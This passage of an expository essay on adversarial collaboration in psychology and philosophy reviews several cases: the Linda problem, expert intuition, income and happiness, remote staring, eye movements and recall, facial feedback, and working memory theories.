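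The James sketch produced no effect, with averages for "and" (15.2) and "and are" (15.6) slightly below the 18.4 for Republicans. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch fit an artist less well than Linda's fit a feminist. Earlier research had found that the effect is more likely when one category fits the sketch well and the other fits badly. The results of all four experiments are consistent with this, since "and" produced an effect in the six cases where the likely and unlikely categories were at least 25 points apart, but not in the two where the gap was 18 points or less.

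### Advice from the participants

Mellers and colleagues thought the main benefit of working together was that both sides were likely to recognise the limits of their claims. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override the representativeness heuristic.

They advise anyone tempted to write a critique of a recent paper, or to run an experiment to refute it, to consider proposing joint research first. Their rule that each side may add an experiment mattered a good deal in their own case. Kahneman would have seemed right about "and are" if they had stopped after the first experiment, and Hertwig would have if they had stopped after the second.

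Some of the advice is about publishing. An author who has more to say than the arbiter allows should say so in a footnote and tell readers where to find the rest. If a rival refuses to cooperate and the arbiter publishes without them, the article should explain what happened. Editors should be warned that requests for major revisions are likely to create impossible problems, because the rivals have already negotiated the text. The three also hoped that editors would one day require rivals to collaborate before, or instead of, publishing separate attacks, and that scholars would feel obliged to accept invitations to collaborate.

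## Expert intuition, happiness and gender bias: collaborations without a new experiment

Kahneman and Hertwig needed new experiments because nobody had tested the wording they were arguing about. In other disputes the evidence already exists, and the rivals disagree about how widely it applies or how to analyse it. They can then debate the question, reanalyse old data or review the literature together. This is cheaper than an experiment, but because the rivals have often seen the evidence already, they find it harder to commit in advance to what it would mean.

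### Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition

Gary Klein is a psychologist who studied how experienced people make decisions at work. In research published in 1986, he and two colleagues found that commanders of firefighting crews usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to choose between two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, they changed it or moved on to the next plan. Researchers in the same tradition studied nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive, although the nurses could not at first say how.

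Kahneman had started from the opposite experience. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain. In 1955 he read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had reviewed about 20 studies comparing the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

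Kahneman invited Klein to work out with him when intuition deserves trust. The project took six or seven years, and colleagues on both sides objected to it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, meaning that something in the situation calls up an answer from memory. On this view, intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that go with certain outcomes, and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

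A fire commander can meet both conditions, because a building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs and the commander has seen many fires. A stock picker fails the first condition, since if public information could predict a share price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein say long-term political forecasting fails it too, because Tetlock had found that experts' forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Poker meets the first condition even though luck decides many hands, because good bets still pay off over time.

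People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

The conditions apply to particular tasks, so a professional can be expert in one part of a job but not another. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Professionals often fail to notice where their skill ends, because a lucky guess feels the same as a recognised pattern. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how confident an expert feels and asking instead about the environment and the expert's history of learning it.

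Part of the original conflict came from using different standards, as it had for Latham and Erez. Klein's colleagues called people experts if their peers regarded them as the best in the field. Kahneman's colleagues compared professionals with the best available statistical model. An experienced clinician can beat a novice and still lose to a formula, so one side could admire someone the other criticised.

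The rivals also agreed about when formulas should replace people, a sore point between their communities. They cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. They argue that formulas do better when the cues are weak, because a formula uses them consistently and people don't, and when the environment is so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. Klein's side got the other side to agree that a good formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that stay the same.

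The paper's subtitle is "A Failure to Disagree", but Kahneman later said in his Edge lecture that "we did not really agree". Both descriptions are fair, because Kahneman and Klein accepted the same conditions for intuitive expertise but had different hunches about how often intuition goes wrong. When an organisation resisted a formal method, Kahneman usually saw the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the method. Kahneman still enjoyed watching smug experts fail, and Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules that lead to stupid mistakes.

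Neither man risked much, because they did not name a finding that would count against either of them, and they admit that other researchers had anticipated many of their conclusions. The conditions are also easy to apply after the fact. If an expert is wrong, one can always say that the environment was not regular enough, much as one can blame a hidden moderator for a failed replication. Someone has to measure the regularity separately, which can be slow, as with Tetlock's 15-year study of political forecasters.

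### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt enjoyment, worry or sadness during a lot of it. Average emotional well-being rose with income up to a point and then levelled off. People often quote the threshold as $75,000 a year, but that was the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

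In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected about 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore went with about the same rise in happiness as going from $100,000 to $200,000, so each extra dollar mattered less as income grew.

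Killingsworth and Kahneman asked Barbara Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda project, to help them find out why they disagreed. Deaton did not take part. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) starts from a concession by each rival. Kahneman accepted that Killingsworth had the more sensitive measure, and therefore that average happiness keeps rising with income. Killingsworth accepted that the plateau was real and should appear somewhere in his own data. They guessed that it would appear only among unhappy people.

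They adjusted the old $90,000 limit for inflation, which gave $97,000, and rounded it to $100,000, the nearest boundary in Killingsworth's income bands. Then they used quantile regression, which tracks how a chosen percentile of happiness, rather than the average, changes as income rises. The 15th percentile, for example, is the level of happiness that 15% of people with a given income fall below. The table gives the slope of happiness against log income at the lower percentiles.

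| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Up to the 15th percentile, the team could not distinguish the slopes above $100,000 from zero. From the 30th percentile to the median, happiness rose at about the same rate above and below $100,000. At the 85th percentile it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which neither rival had expected.

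Killingsworth and colleagues summarise this as a plateau for the least happy 20%, but 15% is safer because the slope at the 20th percentile was marginally positive. The slope changes gradually along the happiness ranking, and the estimates are rough. At the 15th percentile, the margin of error allows a slope of up to about 1.0 for incomes above $100,000, roughly half the slope for incomes below that.

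Both earlier papers could be partly right because the two measures were sensitive to different people. A yes-or-no question cannot separate someone who was fairly happy yesterday from someone who was ecstatic. In the high-income groups, the average score on the positive questions was already 89% of the maximum, leaving little room to detect further gains among happy people. The score did reflect the size of the unhappy minority, which stopped shrinking. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a dementia test that most healthy old people pass easily, so it reveals little about differences in normal ability. If Kahneman and Deaton had called their scale "unhappiness", they could have reported that unhappiness stops falling at a certain income, and nobody would have taken this to describe happy people.

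Killingsworth's scale did register differences among happy people, but he looked only at averages. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out, which left a straight line.

These differences are all small. On a 100-point scale, the median person in a household earning $250,000 a year scored about five points higher than the median person in one earning $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

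Critics have since questioned the part of the result that reconciled the two papers. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the team took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. The team also fitted the slopes below and above it separately, so the lines did not have to meet, and the fitted happiness of the least happy 15% jumps at $100,000. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bent line was not clearly better than a straight one. He thinks any flattening may begin only above $200,000, where there are only about 3,000 of the 33,391 people. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, also reports evidence for a plateau at around $200,000.

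Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object to the joint paper's interpretation of its data. The paper describes an unhappy group whose suffering eases as income rises to $100,000 and hardly at all after that. But the team compared different people at one time and did not adjust for other factors that might affect both income and happiness. The "unhappy group" is also not a fixed set of people. Someone in the bottom 15% at $60,000 might not be there at $150,000 if money solved their problems. Killingsworth and colleagues did say they were only describing associations, but Rohrer and Wenz reply that such disclaimers do little when the question is whether money makes people happier.

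The project still settled the rivals' main disagreement, since Kahneman gave up the claim that average happiness stops rising above a certain income. The finding that happiness levels off among the least happy people is weaker, and neither rival had a strong reason to attack it. It preserved Kahneman's earlier finding for that group and required Killingsworth to concede very little. The safeguards were also lighter than in the Linda project, where Mellers collected the data. Here Killingsworth analysed data he had gathered himself. Outsiders may have to check the points rivals agree on, since rivals check each other on the points they dispute.

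### Gender bias in academic science

Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams, psychologists at Cornell University, and Shulamit Kahn, an economist at Boston University, had published different results on gender bias before they agreed to write a single paper that all three could accept (Conversable Economist, 2023). *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (Kahn, Ceci and Williams, 2023) reviews research from 2000 to 2020 on how universities and journals treat men and women in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent post.

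| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Advantage for women |
| Grant funding (United States) | Parity |
| Journal acceptances | Parity |
| Recommendation letters | Parity |
| Teaching ratings | Bias against women |
| Salary | Bias against women |

The mixed result contradicts both the claim that bias against women is everywhere in academic science and the claim that it has disappeared. Kahn and colleagues recommend moving effort and money to the domains where bias persists.

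They chose these six domains because researchers can measure them and have studied them extensively, so the findings do not cover academic life as a whole. PsyPost notes that the review leaves out evidence from before 2000 and a significant part of the academic workforce, where bias might take other forms. Ceci told PsyPost that some of the findings may well become obsolete. He and Williams had moved on to other subjects after five years on the project.

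Other psychologists look for bias in the norms of science and engineering. The Association for Psychological Science's *Has Academia Become More Gender-Fair for Women?* describes work by Garr-Schultz and colleagues on "masculine defaults", norms that treat behaviour associated with men, such as self-promotion, as the standard everyone should meet. The researchers want departments to remove unnecessary defaults or balance them with other values, and to test whether these changes work.

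This is compatible with the joint review. Suppose a committee rewards self-promotion, gives equally boastful men and women the same score, and sees more boasting from men. A study that compares equally qualified candidates would find no bias, but Garr-Schultz and colleagues would say the criterion is biased. Kahn and colleagues allow that broad social factors may hold women back even where they found no biased treatment. A larger review of the same literature would not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups mean different things by bias.

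### Disputes that no data can settle

A further problem with purely theoretical disputes is that the rivals can go on answering each other indefinitely. Kahneman and Klein stopped when they had a paper that both could sign. McQueen and Müller's procedure ends only when the critic yields to a new argument or the advocate accepts a revision. If the advocate can answer every objection by pointing to what he has already published, the critic has not yet found a serious challenge, and the pair continue working.

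In the first of their two projects, McQueen defended a proposal he had developed with the philosopher David Chalmers that consciousness makes quantum states collapse into definite outcomes. Müller was the critic, and Ian Durham was the neutral mediator. They worked through a minimal example and found that the proposal needs a surprisingly large number of extra terms in its equations.

Then they swapped roles. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate Müller's theory, Algorithmic Idealism, which denies that a physical world exists at the most basic level. According to the theory, a person at any moment is just a pattern of information, called a self state, and the physical world emerges from the laws that govern how one self state follows another. In a simplified version, a self state is a string *x* of zeros and ones, and each new moment adds a bit *b* with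 probability:

*P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)*

Here *P* gives more weight to strings that a short computer program can produce. Orderly continuations are therefore likely and chaotic ones unlikely.

Müller uses this to answer a puzzle in cosmology. Some models of the universe imply that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of short-lived brains, many with exactly your present memories. If these "Boltzmann brains" outnumber ordinary ones, it seems you are probably one of them and about to disintegrate. Müller replies that the number of copies is irrelevant and that you should expect the orderly continuation, which is ordinary life.

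McQueen objected that the theory does not explain what its probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is a real thing that moves from state to state, there is a definite number of selves, but Müller's answer to the puzzle depends on there being no such number. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and the usual candidate is the physical world that the theory leaves out. Müller answered that the theory needs self states but no selves, and that quantum theory predicts well even though physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean.

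McQueen's other objection used one of Müller's own examples, an insect at the edge of a table. Its nervous system may register the edge even if the insect is not aware of it, which makes its fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain might register its chaotic surroundings in the same way, and then its disintegration would be predictable too, and therefore probable. Müller replied with a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a brain *A* and its surroundings *B*, with *S* standing for entropy or disorder, it is:

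*I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)*

This is zero when the brain and its surroundings together are as disordered as possible. Almost all Boltzmann brains come close to that, so their states contain next to no information about the future.

McQueen and Müller judged that they had met their condition. They have a good case on Boltzmann brains. Their joint evaluation accepts that counting such brains does not show that you are one, and the exchange brought out a distinction that Müller's earlier papers had barely discussed, between the whole self state and the part a person can access. Their case is weaker on the meaning of the probabilities. Müller agreed that he has to develop the point further, but both basic postulates are unchanged. No arbiter ruled on either question, and the two leave readers to decide whether the theory has met the objections. They still describe themselves as a realist and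 an idealist.

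## Sceptics and proponents: remote staring, eye movements and facial feedback

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that many people rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, but disagreed about why. Sceptics and proponents disagree about whether an effect exists at all. If the sceptic is right, a joint study should find no effect. But a study can also miss a real effect because its sample was too small or its procedure was wrong, so a proponent can always attribute a null result to one of these flaws.

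### Staring from another room

Between 68% and 94% of people say they have felt an unseen stare and turned round to find someone looking at them. Parapsychologists, who study claims of psychic ability (or "psi"), test this by putting the starer and the person being stared at in separate rooms. Richard Wiseman, a psychologist and sceptic at the University of Hertfordshire, had found no effect in his own experiments, while Marilyn Schlitz, a proponent, had found one in hers. Wiseman and Schlitz's *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* describes how they each ran half of the same experiment in his laboratory in October 1995.

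Each of them tested 16 people, nearly all psychology students from the same pool. Electrodes on two of the participant's fingers recorded the skin's electrical resistance, a sign of arousal. The experimenter was about 20 metres away and could see the participant on closed-circuit television. The experimenter stared at the participant in half of the 32 thirty-second trials and directed attention elsewhere in the rest. Neither person knew the order beforehand, because the experimenter picked a sheet with a random sequence only after leaving the participant. Skin readings tend to drift during a session, so a colleague had arranged the sequences to keep stare trials from bunching at the start.

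Wiseman's participants reacted no differently when he stared (p = 0.64). Schlitz's were more aroused when she stared (p = 0.04), and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. The two researchers' results conflicted again, although they had used the same equipment, building and students.

An experimenter effect occurs when a result depends on who runs the study. Psychologists usually suspect an ordinary cause, such as an experimenter who unintentionally encourages some participants more than others. Wiseman and Schlitz reasoned that an equipment fault should have affected both halves of the study. Cheating would have required several participants, each with a hidden monitor or a password. Faking data would have been difficult for either experimenter, because both took copies of all the data every day. Wiseman and Schlitz also considered explanations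 that assume psychic ability exists. Schlitz might have been better at drawing it out of participants, or both experimenters might have used their own powers to get the results they wanted. The sceptics' organisation Center for Inquiry (2000) objected that an experimenter effect of this kind would be at least as mysterious as the staring effect.

The evidence that the two experimenters' results differed was also weak, because a direct comparison of their groups was not significant (p = 0.17). One result below the 5% threshold and another above it do not show that the two differ. With 16 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

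They repeated the experiment at Schlitz's laboratory in California. According to the article *Richard Wiseman* in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, Schlitz again found an effect (p = 0.05) and Wiseman again got chance results.

The psychologist Caroline Watt then asked each of them what they did during a session. The interviews appear in German in *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005). Schlitz prayed beforehand, chatted with participants until they relaxed, and told them that earlier research suggested the effect was real. While staring she spoke their names and moved her hands. Wiseman described the experiment factually and began. He found staring at the monitor extremely boring and soon stopped trying to provoke a reaction.

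Latham and Erez traced their conflict to a similar unstated difference in how they gave instructions, but the difference here explains much less. A friendly experimenter might make participants calmer or more excited throughout the session, but they still would not know during which half-minutes someone was staring. Unless information leaked between the rooms, Schlitz's manner could matter only if psychic ability existed.

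Psi Encyclopedia's *Psi Research in the United Kingdom* describes a study in which Watt and Ramakers trained people with very strong or very weak paranormal beliefs to run a psi test. Only the believers got results above chance, and their manner or psychic ability might also explain this.

For their third joint study, Wiseman and Schlitz worked with Watt and Dean Radin to investigate why the pair's earlier results had differed, but this time they found no effect. In *Of two minds*, Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006) gave two possible explanations. Either the effect was real and something about the new study had disrupted it, or the earlier results came from chance or subtle flaws and the new study was right. The researchers had not agreed beforehand which explanation a null result would support.

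### Eye movements and recall

In a therapy for post-traumatic stress called EMDR, patients recall a traumatic event while moving their eyes from side to side. Laboratory studies have since reported that making these movements for 30 seconds just before a memory test helps people remember more, especially if they are strongly right-handed. Researchers who accept the effect suggest that the movements activate the two halves of the brain in turn and improve communication between them.

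Three Dutch sceptics, Dora Matzke, Hedderik van Rijn and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, found no benefit in two small pilot studies. They invited two proponents, Sander Nieuwenhuis and Heleen Slagter, to run a joint test, with Maurits van der Molen as referee. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2014) explain how they combined adversarial collaboration with preregistration. Before testing anyone, the rivals posted a public agreement that fixed the design, exclusions and analysis. They also promised to submit the result to a journal whatever it was.

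Strongly right-handed students saw 78 neutral words, one at a time. For the next 30 seconds they followed a circle that jumped left and right, followed one that jumped up and down, or looked at a stationary circle that changed colour. Then they had five minutes to write down all the words they could remember.

The rivals agreed to test at least 20 people in each group and stop once the Bayes factor comparing horizontal movements with no movements passed 10 in favour of either hypothesis. With conventional significance tests, researchers who keep checking the data and stop at the first significant result get too many false positives. Matzke and colleagues used Bayes factors because the strength of the evidence they measure does not depend on why the researchers stopped. The factor passed 10 after five weeks. The rivals agreed to continue for one more week to get firmer evidence on the other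 comparisons, and recorded this amendment.

They analysed data from 73 people. The Bayes factors in the table compare "no difference" with an improvement for the condition named first.

| Comparison | Proponents expected | Sceptics expected | Average words recalled | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal vs none | Horizontal better | No difference | 10.9 vs 15.3 | 15.4 |
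| Horizontal vs vertical | Horizontal better | No difference | 10.9 vs 13.0 | 10.1 |
| Vertical vs none | No difference | No difference | 13.0 vs 15.3 | 9.6 |

The people who moved their eyes from side to side remembered the fewest words. A conventional two-sided test of the same data would show that they did significantly worse than the people who kept their eyes still (p < 0.01), which neither side had predicted. The Bayes factor of 15 is therefore strong evidence against a benefit, but weaker evidence for the sceptics' claim that eye movements make no difference.

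The students also did a task in which people recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "cat" after "dog". Both sides expected this well-known effect, and it appeared clearly, with response times of 494 milliseconds after related words and 527 after unrelated ones. The students were evidently paying attention, and the laboratory could detect a real effect.

The sceptics admitted that chance could have produced the null result, but pointed to their two pilot studies. They suspected that earlier researchers had left null results unpublished or tried several analyses, and noted that studies had used different cut-offs for "strongly right-handed". They also acknowledged that their own expectations could have affected how hard the students tried, because they had collected the data and their experimenter knew which eye movements each student had made. This would be an ordinary experimenter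 effect, and it might also explain why the horizontal group did worse. The sceptics argued, however, that an effect this easy to reverse would be more fragile than the literature suggests.

The proponents were surprised and responded with a p-curve, a graph of the significant p-values in earlier studies. Significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, while a real effect produces many very small ones. Of the 18 p-values they collected, eight were below 0.01, compared with the three or four expected from an even spread. They concluded that the effect was probably real, although four values just under 0.05 suggested that some researchers might have massaged their results. They also reported that seven of the 11 strongest values came from one research group.

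The proponents were "not convinced by a single failure to replicate", though they had become more cautious about the earlier studies. If they accepted the Bayes factor of 15 at face value, they would have needed to be more than 94% sure of the effect beforehand to still think it more likely than not. The earlier studies might have made them that sure, but nobody had asked them to write down a probability.

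Van der Molen had no disputes to settle. He later decided that the agreement was "not watertight", because it should have specified what would make each side give up its view. The rivals had agreed in great detail on how to run the test, but not on what Clark calls the conditions of falsifiability.

### Posed smiles

The facial feedback hypothesis is that people's expressions influence their emotions, so that smiling makes them a little happier. In a famous 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and two colleagues had people hold a pen in their teeth, which forces a sort of smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. The people who held it in their teeth found cartoons funnier. In 2016, 17 teams in a project led by Wagenmakers failed to replicate this result. Strack replied that the teams had filmed their participants, which might have made them self-conscious. A later analysis of 137 studies that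 used many different methods found a small average effect of expressions on emotion.

Strack then joined advocates, critics and researchers without strong views in forming the Many Smiles Collaboration. In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) began with the simplest prediction of the hypothesis, that people who pose a happy expression should report feeling happier than when they pose a neutral one. They then built their disagreements into the design. Some theorists think only a natural-looking smile affects feelings, so the team included tasks that produce more and less natural smiles. Others think a smile can strengthen a feeling but not start one, so half of the participants saw pleasant photographs, such as kittens and rainbows, while they posed.

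The rivals chose two tasks, copying photographs of smiling actors and moving specified facial muscles. Reviewers read the plan before the main data collection, and the team added the pen task after their feedback. The participants thought they were in a study of how movement affects arithmetic. They held each pose for five seconds, did a sum, and rated their happiness from 1 to 7.

Because of the pandemic, 26 research groups collected all the data online, from 3,878 people in 19 countries. The main analysis used only 1,504 of them. The team excluded the 46% of the sample who showed any awareness of the hypothesis, as well as people who failed an attention check or posed badly.

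| Task | People in main analysis | Gain in happiness, happy vs neutral pose (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying smiling actors | 477 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | Over 100 for an effect |
| Moving specified muscles | 421 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.56) | 25 to 39 for an effect |
| Pen in teeth or lips | 606 | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) | 6 to 9 for no effect |

The rivals had planned for objections to a positive result. Participants might guess the purpose and try to oblige the experimenter, but the effect remained after the team excluded anyone who had guessed. Participants might also dislike keeping a blank face, so the team compared the happy poses with filler tasks such as tapping a leg. Against these tasks, the gain in happiness was about the same for copying actors (0.48) but fell to 0.20 for moving facial muscles. Participants were slightly less happy after the pen smile than after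 the filler task.

The critics signed a paper that reports "strong evidence of facial feedback effects", but they did not have to concede everything. The effect was about as large as that of looking at the photographs, and many of the co-authors doubted that smiling exercises would do much for people's well-being. The paper has a single discussion and the team registered a single set of predictions, so readers cannot tell how much any particular critic's view changed.

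The advocates also had to explain the null result for the pen task. Participants rated the pen smile as feeling less genuine than the other two, and according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows that a posed smile can improve mood* (2022), holding a pen may involve clenching the teeth, which a real smile does not. When the team relaxed its exclusion rules, the pen produced a small gain of 0.14 with a Bayes factor over 100. But that sample included people who had guessed the study's purpose, and the team had said beforehand that it would treat this analysis as a weaker test.

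### Why a null is easier to explain away

The proponents of eye movements kept their belief after a null result, while the critics of facial feedback accepted a positive one. Part of the reason is that a positive result can be stronger evidence than a null one. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, a positive result is *power / 0.05* times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not, where power is the test's chance of detecting a real effect. A null result is *0.95 / (1 − power)* times as probable if the effect is not real as if it is.

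| Power | Positive result favours the effect by | Null result favours no effect by |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

A small study that finds no effect is almost no evidence that the effect is absent, so Wiseman's null result from 16 people gave Schlitz little reason to doubt hers. A null result becomes as informative as a positive one only when power reaches 95%, which requires a large sample. A Bayes factor can also distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a failure to find one, which Wiseman's p-value of 0.64 cannot. In the smile study, the Bayes factor for the pen task favoured no effect, while the one for the photograph task, at 0.71 to 1.25, was inconclusive.

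A larger sample cannot remove doubt about an auxiliary assumption, such as that the task can produce the effect. If a proponent gives that assumption a 75% chance of being true, a null result at 95% power counts against the effect by only about 3.5 to 1, and no sample size could raise that above 4 to 1. A positive result would still count for the effect by more than 14 to 1. The same doubt applies to null findings in the joint test of two theories of consciousness. Rivals can reduce it by agreeing on the task, as both teams did, and by including several tasks or one with a known effect.

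Sceptics can resist positive results too, if the evidence is weak and the claim is improbable. Wiseman still called himself rather sceptical after Schlitz's two successes. Matzke and colleagues cite a finding that 70% of p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 in experimental psychology correspond to a Bayes factor of three or less. If each of Schlitz's results had a Bayes factor of three, they would multiply the odds by nine, and someone who initially gave remote staring a one in a thousand chance would still put it below one in a hundred.

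The pen task had 606 people in the main analysis, so the advocates could not blame a small sample. The upper end of its interval was 0.15, well below the gains from the other tasks. The advocates may be right that a pen does not produce a proper smile, but the same objection applies to the 1988 experiment, so making it means giving up the best-known evidence for the hypothesis.

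## Working memory and ageing: three laboratories over several years

Three groups of psychologists who study working memory kept their adversarial collaboration going for about four years, whereas the eye-movement rivals ran one joint experiment and Kahneman and Hertwig ran three. Ten of the psychologists then described how their views had changed in *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020), where they call the project the longest adversarial collaboration they have come across.

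Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at a given moment, such as the start of a sentence while reading the end. The researchers in the dispute all agreed that it has a tight limit but disagreed about the cause.

### Three accounts of the limit

Robert Logie, of the University of Edinburgh, defends the multicomponent theory. According to this theory, the mind has one temporary store for the sounds of words, another for what things look like, and separate tools for working on information. People can hold more in the sound store by silently repeating its contents. Remembering letters and doing sums use different parts of the system, so a healthy person should be able to do both at once with little loss in performance, if neither task is too hard for them. Some support for the theory comes from patients whose brain damage has impaired their short-term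 memory for speech sounds and little else.

Pierre Barrouillet of the University of Geneva and Valérie Camos of the University of Fribourg think that memories fade within seconds unless attention refreshes them, and that people can attend to only one thing at a time, so letters a person is trying to remember fade while they work on a sum. They call this theory time-based resource sharing. They also accept that there is a separate store for speech sounds, but think it holds only about four letters.

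Nelson Cowan and Moshe Naveh-Benjamin, of the University of Missouri, work with Cowan's embedded-processes theory. In this theory, working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, and it contains a focus of attention that can hold three to five items. Letters and sums compete for that space. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, Logie explains that Cowan was mainly interested in consciousness and links the focus of attention to what a person is conscious of. Logie thinks some memory processing happens outside awareness.

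The groups therefore disagreed mainly about what happens when someone holds letters in mind while doing arithmetic. Psychologists call any resulting drop in performance a dual-task cost. Logie expected little or none, and the other two groups expected a clear one.

### The arrangement

Logie, Barrouillet and Camos decided to apply for a grant to find out why their results conflicted. They invited Cowan because he had a third theory and already worked well with Logie. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the work from 2016 to 2020. The project's public data record, *Working Memory Across the Adult Lifespan*, lists 17 experiments.

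Before most experiments, the groups preregistered their methods, their analyses and each side's predictions. Two of the three laboratories then ran the experiment at the same time. In the first series they used the same model of laptop, monitor, headphones and button box.

The project had no formal arbiter. Its postdoctoral fellows partly filled the role, because they were less committed to a theory than the professors and could help when the professors could not agree. They made long visits to one another's laboratories and were first authors on most of the papers.

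Logie's group attributed the old conflict to a difference in procedure. His laboratory normally adjusted the difficulty of each task to the individual, and the others normally did not. If everyone gets the same list, it may be easy for one student and overwhelming for another, so a laboratory that recruits students with low capacity will find large drops in performance when two tasks are combined. The groups agreed to adjust the difficulty for each participant in every joint experiment.

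### Letters and sums

*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first four experiments, run with students in Edinburgh and Switzerland. Each student began with lists of five letters. The experimenters lengthened the lists after a pair of trials with at least 80% correct and shortened them after a worse pair, until they found the longest list the student could manage. They found each student's limit for sums in the same way. On average, students in Experiment 1 could manage about six letters, and eight sums in ten seconds.

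In the main trials, the letters came at one per second. For the next ten seconds the student either waited or pressed a button to judge whether sums such as "3 + 5 = 8" were correct, and then recalled the letters in order. In some blocks students also repeated "ba" aloud twice a second, which prevents silent rehearsal. In Experiments 3 and 4 they did this throughout, including while the experimenters were measuring their limits.

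Doherty and colleagues express each drop in performance as a multiple of the standard deviation between participants. The groups had agreed to call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table compares the groups' predictions with the drops in performance when participants did both tasks together.

| Experiment | Cost to | Logie | Barrouillet and Camos | Cowan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
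| 1: letters on screen, 64 people | Letters | Small | Medium | Large | 0.73 |
| | Sums | None | Medium | Large | None |
| 2: spoken letters, 64 people | Letters | None | Medium | Medium | 1.21 |
| | Sums | None | Small or medium | Medium | 0.43 |
| 3: letters on screen, limits found while saying "ba", 32 people | Letters | None or small | Medium | Larger than in 1 and 2 | 1.64 |
| | Sums | None | Large | None | None |
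| 4: spoken letters, limits found while saying "ba", 32 people | Letters | None or small | Same as in 3 | Larger than in 2 | 1.32 |
| | Sums | None or small | Some | None | 0.42 |

Doing arithmetic consistently made people forget letters, contrary to Logie's prediction. Remembering letters impaired arithmetic only when people had heard the letters, and then only moderately, which counted against the other two groups' theories. In the first three experiments, arithmetic impaired memory somewhat more in Edinburgh than in Switzerland, the opposite of what we would expect if experimenters had been nudging students towards their own theory.

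Repeating "ba" hurt memory more than the sums did, with effects of 2.96 and 2.00 in the first two experiments, but did not affect the arithmetic. Barrouillet and Camos had correctly predicted this larger effect on memory, and that the two effects would simply add up.

Each group made 12 predictions for Experiments 1 and 2, including those about "ba". Barrouillet and Camos correctly predicted whether an effect would appear in nine of them, Logie's group in seven and Cowan's in five. Doherty and colleagues did not pick a winner, and the count is too crude to justify one, because the groups had to predict every result, often in a hurry, and cared about some predictions much more than others. Cowan and colleagues later admitted that they could not always document which predictions were central to a theory and which were guesses to fill a gap, so each group could decide afterwards which of its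 failures mattered.

### What each group did with its failures

Logie's group had the most to explain after the first two experiments. They blamed how the team had measured people's memory limits. Students had been free to rehearse, so a limit of six letters reflected rehearsal, and perhaps other tricks, as well as the store for speech sounds. If students said "ba" while the experimenters measured their limits, the lists should be short enough for the stores to hold unaided, and the sums should do little harm. This revision was useful because it led to a new prediction, but in Experiments 3 and 4, which tested it, the sums harmed memory more than before.

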